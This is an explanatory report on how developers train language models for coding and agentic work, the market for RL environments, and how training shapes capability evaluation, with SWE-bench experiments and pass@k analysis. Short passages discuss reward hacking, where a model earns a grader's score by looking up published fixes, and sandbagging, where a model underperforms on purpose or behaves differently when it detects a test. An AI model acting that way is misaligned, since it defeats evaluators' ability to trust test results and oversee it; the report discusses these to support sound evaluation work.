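# Which capabilities AI developers deliberately train for, and what that means for capability evaluation

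## How models acquire capabilities and what an evaluation measures

A large language model gains some abilities from general training and others because its developer deliberately trains for them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first train a model on a vast amount of text. They then train it further on particular skills, especially writing software and agentic tasks, which involve using tools over many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers, governments and outside researchers use it to judge, among other things, whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, and so whether it needs stronger safeguards.

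What developers train a model to do affects its test results. A model may score high in programming because its developers invested heavily in that skill, and low in some dangerous skill only because nobody trained it for that. Interpreting either score requires some knowledge of how training works. It also requires a fixed definition of *capability*, which here means what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to try, as distinct from what it does by default.

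### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. In *pretraining*, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. A run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and many partly developed skills. Developers shape even this stage by choosing the text, and they can leave out documents that contain dangerous knowledge.

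All the training that follows is called *post-training*. According to the same survey, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Leading developers publish little about their post-training, so the clearest view comes from an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and gives test scores after each stage of training.

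The team pretrained its smaller model on 5.9 trillion tokens, then gave it a short "midtraining" on 100 billion more, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Those extra tokens, under 2% of the total, raised the model's combined maths score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. Some of that rise may come from practice with the format of the questions, because the mix also contained worked instructions and reasoning. Even so, the result shows that a small amount of targeted data can considerably improve a skill before post-training begins.

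*Supervised fine-tuning* comes next. The model learns to imitate good responses to example requests. This teaches it to answer a request instead of continuing the text, along with whatever skills the examples contain. The examples also limit what it can learn. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their fine-tuned model to copy more reasoning from another strong model, its performance fell. They got better results by training it on pairs of better and worse responses, a method called preference tuning.

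In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from examples. A grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The score is a *verifiable reward* if it comes from a check a computer can run, such as comparing the model's answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer. For agentic work, the model makes its attempts in an *RL environment*, a simulated workplace with an automatic grader. Developers build these environments or buy them.

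*Safety tuning* teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Developers usually mix it in with the rest of post-training, which uses the same methods. About 86,000 of the 2.25 million fine-tuning examples for the larger Olmo model concerned safety. Safety tuning certainly changes how the model responds to a request.

The scores of that larger model show how unevenly post-training acts.

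| Test | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

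The RL tasks covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Instruction following improved most, while factual recall, which the training did not reward, declined. The safety score rose by almost 15 points during the longer run, although safety was not one of the training areas.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs the program's unit tests, short automatic checks that its parts behave as they should. The model makes eight attempts. Two pass and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. A common way to learn from such a batch is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced. It grades each attempt against the others in its group:

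advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of passing attempts more probable and those of failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the model followed a wrong lead before finding the bug in a passing attempt, training reinforces those steps too.

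For pass-or-fail rewards, the formula simplifies. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that with a pass rate *p*, a success gets +√((1−p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1−p)), so the rarer outcome counts more. A single success in eight attempts would get +2.65, while seven successes in eight would get +0.38 each.

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail, with a mean of 0. In either case, the task does not change the model's weights. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and their academic partners discarded such tasks during training and drew new ones until each batch was full of tasks with mixed results. Adding that rule raised their model's score on a maths contest from 42 to 50.

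So a developer who wants to train a skill needs tasks of the right difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Several said that a model should pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that every attempt fails is about 85% in a group of eight and 27% in a group of 64. One interviewee would drop a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time.

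This also means that RL of this kind starts from things the model already does sometimes. Mroueh's proof that training raises the success rate assumes that the rate starts above zero. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether RL ever adds new capabilities or only sharpens old ones. The dispute matters less for evaluation than it might seem, because raising a model's success rate at fixing a bug from one in fifty to 70% turns it from a model of little use into a working tool in either case. Sharpening can also build on itself, since a model that has learned easier tasks may begin to succeed at ones that were hopeless at the start.

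The calculation uses the grader's score and does not include what the developer wanted. A model can sometimes earn that score without doing the intended task, which is called *reward hacking*. In a bug-fixing environment, the model might look up a published solution or open a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

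### Three things a test may measure

A model's score of 25% on bug fixing could measure what it does by default, what it can do with good elicitation, or what it could do after modest further training, and these can differ greatly.

Default behaviour is what an ordinary user gets from the released model with an ordinary prompt. Measuring it is useful for judging everyday use, but the result mixes ability with willingness, because a model that refuses scores zero. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates the two, using "capabilities" for what a system can do and "propensities" for what it tends to do.

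*Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator makes, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning, to bring out a model's best performance. Some elicitation takes little effort. If the model in the worked example has a 25% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, then eight tries and a test suite to identify a successful one give a success about 90% of the time. Better software around the model can raise scores further. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw, on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. In the original evaluation, the model exploited 5% of them. Another team gave it better tools and instructions without changing its weights, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The original evaluation's *elicitation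 gap*, the difference between a measured score and the score that realistic further effort could reach, was therefore at least 95 percentage points.

Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, so developers often run internal tests on a *helpful-only model*, a version without refusal training. A failure on such a model is less likely to be a refusal that looks like inability.

Asking what a model could do after further training is asking about a model that does not exist yet but could soon. For Olmo, another 1,550 steps of the same RL on the same data raised the precise instruction following score from 47.6 to 68.1. Evaluators can test the effect of further training by fine-tuning the model themselves. There is no clear line between this and elicitation. Fine-tuning that only stops a model from refusing, or gets it to use a tool in the right format, brings out a capability the model already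 had, while fine-tuning on hundreds of worked examples of a skill probably adds capability. Evaluators have to argue for how they classify the cases in between.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fixes a bug during a test has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have needed a better prompt, different tools, or a second try. This is why Barnett and Thiergart treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

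A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability only if the model used the tested skill to earn it. Reward hacking can produce a score without the skill, as can contamination, where the test questions were in the training data. The bound also holds only for tasks like those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests before release and worse in real conditions. A model may therefore be capable of a higher score on the test and still perform worse in real use than its score suggests.

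An upper bound on a model's capability would be more valuable for safety, because a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue that it *cannot* do something. A low score establishes this only if the test covers every route to the harm in question, the elicitation is at least as good as any later user's, the model tried to do well, and nobody trains it further, which requires keeping the weights out of other hands.

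Barnett and Thiergart think the premises about elicitation could in principle hold for human misuse of an existing model. Evaluators would need to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do, and they have some advantages, such as access to a version without safety training and the means to fine-tune it. Outperforming amateurs seems achievable, but outperforming a state with its own specialists is doubtful, and evaluators lose most of their advantage once the weights are public.

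The premise that the model tried is different because extra effort by evaluators does not obviously establish it. A model might underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a capable system can exactly reproduce the behaviour of one that lacks an ability, so behavioural tests alone cannot set an upper bound on ability unless the system cooperates. The argument is only that this is possible, not that any particular model does it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators now need to justify separately the premise that the model tried.

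An evaluator can honestly claim only that people with a given level of skill, set of tools and budget did not get the model past a certain point, and those conditions are part of the finding. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on offensive uses of AI, therefore recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds and describe the elicitation used to obtain them.

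### Four choices about a skill

For any given skill, a developer can train for it, leave it alone, deliberately avoid it or deliberately reduce it.

Developers *train for* a skill when they choose data, tasks or rewards to improve it, as the Olmo team did with mathematics. They *leave it alone* when they aim no training at it, but other training can still change it. *DeepSeekMath* reports that after RL on about 144,000 questions from two sets of maths problems, the model did better on every benchmark in the evaluation, including Chinese ones that the RL data did not cover. Gains like those on the Chinese benchmarks are *by-product capabilities*. Training can also weaken a skill it does not target. In another experiment from the same paper, a small model reached 25.0% on a programming test after training on code, then fell back to 12.2% after training on mathematics.

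A developer *deliberately avoids* a skill by keeping relevant material out of training, for instance by filtering documents on dangerous subjects from the pretraining text or not building RL tasks that would exercise the skill. This is difficult because the model may still acquire the skill as a by-product of learning a related one. A developer *deliberately reduces* a skill by training the model to be worse at something it has already learned. Researchers call one form of this unlearning, and *RULE* (2025) applies group-relative RL to it. Safety tuning can look like skill reduction from the outside because it also lowers the released model's score on harmful tasks, but it directly targets the model's willingness to do them.

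A score of 20% on a test means different things in the four cases. Where the developer trained for the skill, training has probably already brought out much of what the evaluator would otherwise have to elicit, so the elicitation gap may be small. Barnett and Thiergart expected something like this for models trained on agentic tasks, though they called it a very uncertain prediction. Where the developer left the skill alone, the model may be capable of considerably more than anyone has tried to elicit. Where the developer deliberately avoided training the skill, the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do after a little training. Where the developer deliberately reduced the skill, the evaluator has to find out whether the model has lost it or whether it is only harder to elicit.

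## Why developers train for coding and agentic work

Post-training can improve many skills, but each needs its own supply of tasks, and software engineering tasks are in the greatest demand. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe buyers now acquire failed startups just to turn their private code into training tasks.

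Developers train models to code partly because a computer can grade the work and a model can attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. Customers also pay for coding help, and developers use it themselves to build their next models. Developers hope, too, that practice on long coding tasks will make a model better at other kinds of work.

### Work that a computer can grade

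When programmers fix a bug, they often add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. An AI developer can give a model the old code and grade its repair with the same test. The project's history therefore supplies a ready-made problem, solution and grader. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that data vendors spend heavily on companies' private code repositories for this reason.

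A good slide presentation is much harder to grade than a bug fix. In ChinaTalk's example, a vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint, then hires management consultants or designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the slides. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks most work is more like making slides than fixing bugs. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that even when an expert has shown one good way to do a job, it is hard to know whether a different way would have worked. Ho now sells training datasets, so he gains if developers agree with him. But his argument explains an advantage of unit tests, which check the result however the model reached it.

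Unit tests are still an incomplete grader. One of the people Barber and Denain interviewed pointed out that many solutions may pass the same tests while some are much better engineered. A model trained on such tests learns to write code that works but may not be easy for other people to maintain. An evaluation that uses the same kind of tests cannot detect whether the code is easy to maintain.

### Attempts that start from the same place

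Models have improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though a computer can easily check whether a model has ordered the right item from a website. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as automatically gradable: a developer must be able to run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that always starts in the same state and responds in the same way. A thousand coding agents can each work in an identical copy of a container, a package that holds the code and the software needed to run it, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising purchases on its site.

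The identical start matters because group relative policy optimization compares attempts with one another, which is fair only if they all faced the same task. Suppose eight agents try to buy an item from a real shop that has two left in stock. The two quickest succeed and get an advantage of +1.73 each, and the other six get −0.58, as in the bug-fixing example. Training would then make the six agents' steps less likely, even if they did everything right except arrive in time.

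Grindability also helps with hard tasks. A model needs many attempts to succeed once at these tasks, and it can make them quickly only if they run in parallel. According to Kourabi and Patel, the infrastructure behind Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

Dwarkesh Patel gives other reasons for the slower progress on computer use. Pretraining includes less high-quality visual material, and video quickly fills the limited amount of input models can handle at once. Developers can also pay someone to build a copy of a website so that models can practice on it repeatedly. But no adequate copy exists for some work, such as winning an election or building a company, which takes months or years and can't be rerun a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. He expects models to make little progress on such work until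 they can learn from far fewer examples.

### What customers pay for

Developers do not seem to choose what to train for mainly by how easy it is to grade and repeat. Maths is easier than coding in both respects, since most problems need no environment, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that maths "might be shrinking" as a training area, and another said that maths tasks carry over less well to other skills. A founder who sells environments said that developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable.

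Coding is valuable to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's advances in coding and cybersecurity have attracted new business customers. In November 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 people who make purchasing decisions at American companies. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 54% of what companies spent on AI for coding and 40% of what they spent on language models overall. Menlo is an Anthropic investor, so its estimate warrants some caution.

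These figures describe Anthropic's share of the market, not coding's share of Anthropic's revenue. The company's total revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and the article discusses whether demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its other products is close to saturation. If it is, Anthropic would have a commercial reason to train more for other kinds of work.

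### Models that help build models

AI developers write a lot of software, so they use their own coding models. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives later figures from the prospectus: Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

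Anthropic supplied all these numbers. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, because a model can easily write more code than a project needs. METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive.

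The estimate of 1.9 is more convincing than the employees' impressions, but it comes from benchmark scores. If Anthropic has trained more heavily for the skills those benchmarks measure, the scores may have risen faster than the models' general abilities.

Even so, this gives developers a reason to value coding beyond what customers pay for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI. Better coding models can also make it cheaper to train other skills. Dwarkesh Patel expects these models to eventually build accurate copies of websites and office programs, which would remove one of the main obstacles to training for computer use. Rebuilding whole applications would also give the models good coding practice.

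### The hope that skills transfer

Developers cannot build a training environment for every job. Dwarkesh Patel describes their plan as a bet that practice on millions of gradable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will teach a model general problem-solving habits, such as recovering from errors and working for weeks on an open-ended project. If the bet is right, training on coding is worthwhile even for a developer that cares mostly about other work.

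He doubts that transfer is strong enough. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short inputs may get worse on long ones. He argues that if skills do not carry over reliably from short inputs to long ones, they may not carry over from office exercises to running a business. He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about input length and only indirectly about skills.

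Two sellers of training material are also sceptical about how well models generalise. Ho left OpenAI convinced that language models generalise poorly. Chetan Rane, who leads products for agents and RL environments at the data company Scale AI, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". Both men have a financial interest in that conclusion, because developers have to buy more environments when a model's skills transfer less.

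Developers are paying for many imitation spreadsheets and customer databases, which suggests that they do not fully trust coding practice to make a model good at office work. If coding practice were enough, they would have little reason to buy these.

### What an environment costs

More than 35 companies sell RL environments, by Kourabi and Patel's count in January 2026, and most are startups with fewer than 20 employees. Older data companies, such as Surge, Turing and Mercor, also sell them. Buyers usually get an environment and a set of tasks to do in it. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

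| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task (rare) | about $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a vendor | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

The price of an ordinary website copy comes from SemiAnalysis, and the other prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, many of which were with vendors. An industry digest by bayesiansapien (2026) gives a higher figure, quoting the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI spend over $10 million on single environments. Much of the difference may be because people in the industry use "environment" for anything from one container to a large collection of tasks.

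After acquiring a task, a developer must also pay for the compute the model uses to attempt it. Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering environments, estimates that RL training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. A faulty task that cost $200 could therefore waste 12 times its price in compute. Mechanize benefits if this estimate persuades customers to buy better tasks, but the wasted compute would still cost more than the task even if the estimate were several times too high.

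In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, a developer could buy 500,000 tasks with $1 billion, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion in compute at Mechanize's rate. At $200 per task, it could buy 5 million tasks and would need $12 billion of compute. Lambert puts actual spending lower, at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

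Even the larger sum is small compared with a leading developer's total spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the previous year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in The Indian Express. If it spent the same amount in the second half, $1 billion would be less than 6% of the year's total. That total includes the cost of running Claude for customers, so environments would be a larger share of training costs alone. Spending on environments is therefore a fairly small part of the budget, but it determines which skills a much larger amount of compute is used to improve.

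Vendors say finding experts is easier than supervising them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about contractors who get a language model to write the tasks they are paid to write. A researcher at one AI developer complained about hastily generated website copies that are too buggy to use. These problems are likely to get worse as buyers move beyond maths and coding to office work, where there are fewer ready-made tasks.

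The interviewees expected training on office work to grow quickly. Typical tasks include filing an expense report, updating customer records or making slides from a short brief. Some vendors now build whole fictional companies. Turing invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, internal emails and office gossip, according to *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, a report by the radio station WOWO that relays an article in The Atlantic. Another simulation concerns a wrongful-death lawsuit and contains more than 100 invented documents. Coding environments are also becoming more like a real job, with a task tracker and a code editor as well as the code.

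### Different buyers, different skills

Rane told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that developers used to have much the same goals but were now diverging, with some concentrating on coding, some on business customers and others on consumers. He also said that more than half of Scale's training work involved RL, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

Rane sells environments for specialised skills, so a more specialised market would suit his company. He may also have an incomplete view of the market. Kourabi and Patel report that several developers mostly stopped buying from Scale after Meta absorbed much of it, because they did not want Meta to learn what data they needed.

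Their account of the buyers partly supports him. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors and focuses on coding, with computer use another priority and biology growing. OpenAI appears to use fewer vendors but spend more in total, because it is developing more products at once. It has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams decide what to buy and have mostly wanted coding and computer use. All three developers therefore train for coding, and they differ more in what else they train for. One company's model may beat another's at booking travel simply because its developer bought copies of more travel websites.

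Chinese developers buy some of the same products. In November 2026, ChinaTalk named American vendors that sell to them and put their total data sales, including RL environments, at about half a billion dollars. That total is uncertain. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces a figure of the same size to a Forbes report, in which two data entrepreneurs relied on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figures for individual companies are firmer. Mercor gets about 2% of its revenue from China, while AfterQuery gets around half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue there.

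A Chinese developer can avoid wasting compute on bad tasks by buying an environment that an American developer has already found useful. Exclusive contracts only partly prevent this, because a vendor that cannot resell an environment can still use what it learned to build a similar one. Lambert's account suggests that this trade should not be overestimated, because Chinese developers have often found outside data poor and built their own environments. American developers are also building more of their environments in-house, partly to avoid paying vendors' profit margins and partly to keep their priorities secret.

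### What a published recipe contains

The clearest published recipes for agentic training are for code. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks. The method starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software) from about 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Filters keep those that fix a clearly described problem, change more than one file, and add or alter a test. A language model then reads each project's installation files and writes instructions for setting the project up in a container.

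The next step is to run the tests before and after applying the human programmer's fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails beforehand, every failing test passes afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing that already worked. At the end, 21,336 tasks remain, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

A second method, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each project by breaking working software. A language model inserts subtle errors or undoes an old fix, and a simple program makes mechanical changes such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement. The method keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. These bugs are plentiful, but pull requests show the kinds of mistakes programmers really make. Kourabi and Patel infer that frontier developers probably combine the two approaches.

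DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to the same analysis. Buying that many tasks at the vendors' usual prices would cost between about $5 million and $49 million, which gives developers a reason to generate them automatically. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments contributed a great deal to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, especially to making slides and spreadsheets. They also estimated that in January 2026, when most Chinese developers were still at an early stage with RL, Alibaba's Qwen team was using only about 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining.

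Training recipes can differ greatly even between models with similar aims. ChinaTalk reports that Mistral Large 4, a French model, made most of its gains in RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning. This may be because Chinese developers do more distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers. If so, a model can pick up a skill that another company's model learned in RL environments, even if its own developer never bought any.

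### What developers do not disclose

No frontier developer appears to publish a full account of which skills it trained for, how many tasks it used for each and how much compute each received. Even the vendors that supply training environments often do not know how customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used his company's environments for RL and how much they used them to generate worked examples for fine-tuning.

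Vendors' catalogues give some clues about what developers train for. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* lists tasks in code repositories, on the command line and in office software, chosen from cases where the best models still fail. Scale recommends one of its coding products for both training and evaluation. It promises to keep its data separate from the test sets of its public benchmarks, which should prevent contamination. But a model trained on thousands of tasks very similar to a benchmark's may still do much better on that benchmark than on ordinary work, and evaluators could not tell from its score how much of this training it had received.

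Even a complete list of purchases would not fully show what a developer trains for. The same catalogue offers penetration-testing tasks, in which a model tries to break into a computer system, for measuring dangerous skills before release, but a buyer could presumably also train on them. ChinaTalk points out that ordinary coding environments also help a model learn to find and exploit security flaws, so a developer can strengthen its model's offensive cyber skills without buying anything labelled cybersecurity.

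## Software engineering and the SWE-bench tests

Frontier developers keep their methods for training coding models private, but several smaller teams have trained coding agents and published the starting model, the training tasks, and the scores before and after training. These teams usually report results on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. Frontier developers have also reported SWE-bench scores.

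### How a SWE-bench task works

Each task comes from a resolved issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the format. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed it. It writes a change to the code, and a grader runs two groups of tests the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes before and after the human fix, and catches changes that break something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

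In the 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues reported that the best model solved 1.96% of the issues. Some of the tasks were unfair, for example because the tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Because this smaller set leaves out many unfair tasks, scores on it are not directly comparable with the 1.96%.

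Developers can also use this format for training, with the test results as the reward. Collections such as SWE-rebench supply thousands of such tasks, so developers can train a model extensively for SWE-bench without using any SWE-bench tasks.

### Three experiments with visible training

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an agent that the company trained with a team called Agentica. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and used only RL. The 4,500 training tasks came from R2E-Gym, and the team removed any from the same projects as SWE-bench Verified. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks. An attempt earned 1 if the code passed a selection of the project's tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The run took 200 steps, or about 100,000 attempts, and lasted six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. The team also tried two other task collections,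 but the model improved little. It often failed every attempt at a task, and a model learns nothing from such tasks in group-relative training.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes how a team at the cloud company Nebius trained the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The team used 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench, after removing those with unclear descriptions, very large fixes or tests that gave inconsistent results. The model attempted each task ten times, and the team fine-tuned it on its 6,548 successful attempts. They then trained it with RL in two stages, allowing twice as many turns per task in the second.

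In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to fix bugs without running any code during training. They collected about 11 million pull requests and selected bug fixes from them. They gave the model the issue and the relevant files, then scored its answer from 0 to 1 by how closely the text resembled the human fix. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. This reward takes little compute, but it penalises a correct fix that looks different from the human one. The team also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the average reward stayed near zero throughout training.

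| Experiment and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI: SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues: SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| Golubev and colleagues: new tasks from May | 14.5% | 35.0% |
| Golubev and colleagues: new tasks from June | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Wei and colleagues: repairs on Verified, with the right files supplied | 5.4% | 34.8% |

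Wei and colleagues' headline score of 41.0% on Verified has no matching score from before training. Their system reached it by writing 500 candidate fixes for each issue and using tests to choose one. The repair scores in the table instead compare single answers from both models.

Much of the improvement came from learning to use the required format. Golubev and colleagues found that their starting model failed mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands. Fine-tuning the model on its own successes raised its score to 20.5% before any RL. In the Meta experiment, the starting model formatted only 12.2% of its edits correctly, compared with 95.6% for the trained model. Yet dividing the repair scores by these rates shows that about 44% of the starting model's correctly formatted edits fixed the issue, compared with 36% of the trained model's.

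That comparison is probably unfair to the trained model, because the starting model may have got the format right mostly on easy issues. A better comparison is with a version that Wei and colleagues trained by supervised fine-tuning, which formatted 96.2% of its edits correctly and solved 29.6% of the issues. The RL model scored about five points higher, a gain that formatting cannot explain. Without any further training, the starting model's score rose from 5.4% to 16.6% when the researchers took 20 answers, discarded the badly formatted ones and chose among the rest by majority vote. An evaluator who reported 5.4% would have left a large elicitation gap.

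### Does RL create ability or make it reliable?

A model that solves a task once in 50 attempts has a very low score on a single attempt, but it can do the task. *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, captures this. Evaluators estimate it by making *n* attempts at a task, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the number of successes, *c*:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

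Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all failures. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 25%, and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. The evaluator then averages pass@k over all the tasks.

In a 2025 paper, Yue and colleagues used pass@k to argue that RL mostly makes existing ability reliable. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the base models could already find the solutions, and that training made those solutions more frequent while narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. They thought distillation, unlike RL, could add new ability.

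Later replies disputed this. Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model with hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead. In *ProRL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it could solve some problems the base model could not, however many attempts the base model had. Both replies may be right about different things, since Wen and colleagues changed how to count successes and the Nvidia team changed the training.

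Lucky guesses are a smaller problem in software engineering, because a random change to the code is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Golubev and colleagues report that training raised their agent's pass@10 on Verified from 31.0% to 58.4%. If the starting model had had the same 11.4% chance on every task, ten attempts each would have solved about 70% of them. It solved less than half that many, so its successes must have been concentrated in a minority of tasks. Training therefore made over a quarter of the benchmark newly solvable within ten attempts, as well as making the agent more reliable on tasks it already solved fairly often.

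This still does not settle the dispute, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a small chance of success from none. A model with a 1% chance of solving a task will fail all ten attempts about 90% of the time. If training raises that chance to 10%, the model will succeed at least once about 65% of the time, and the task will seem newly solved. With 256 attempts, the model would have succeeded at least once about 92% of the time even at the original 1% chance. Running that many attempts at a long coding task is expensive, which may be one reason why the clearest evidence comes from maths.

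Giving a model repeated attempts can still help an evaluator predict the effect of training. On all three of Golubev and colleagues' test sets, the starting model's pass@10 was within eight points of the trained model's pass@1. How close the scores are depends on using ten attempts, and one experiment cannot show that the match would hold elsewhere. But an evaluator who knew only the starting score of 11.4% would have greatly underestimated what modest training could achieve.

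Pass@k can also overstate what a user will get, because the user has to identify the successful attempt. Together AI reports that its agent solved 71.0% of Verified tasks at least once in 16 attempts. When software used a trained judge and newly written tests to choose one of the 16, the score was 59%. A user who could check every attempt easily and without error would get the full 71%.

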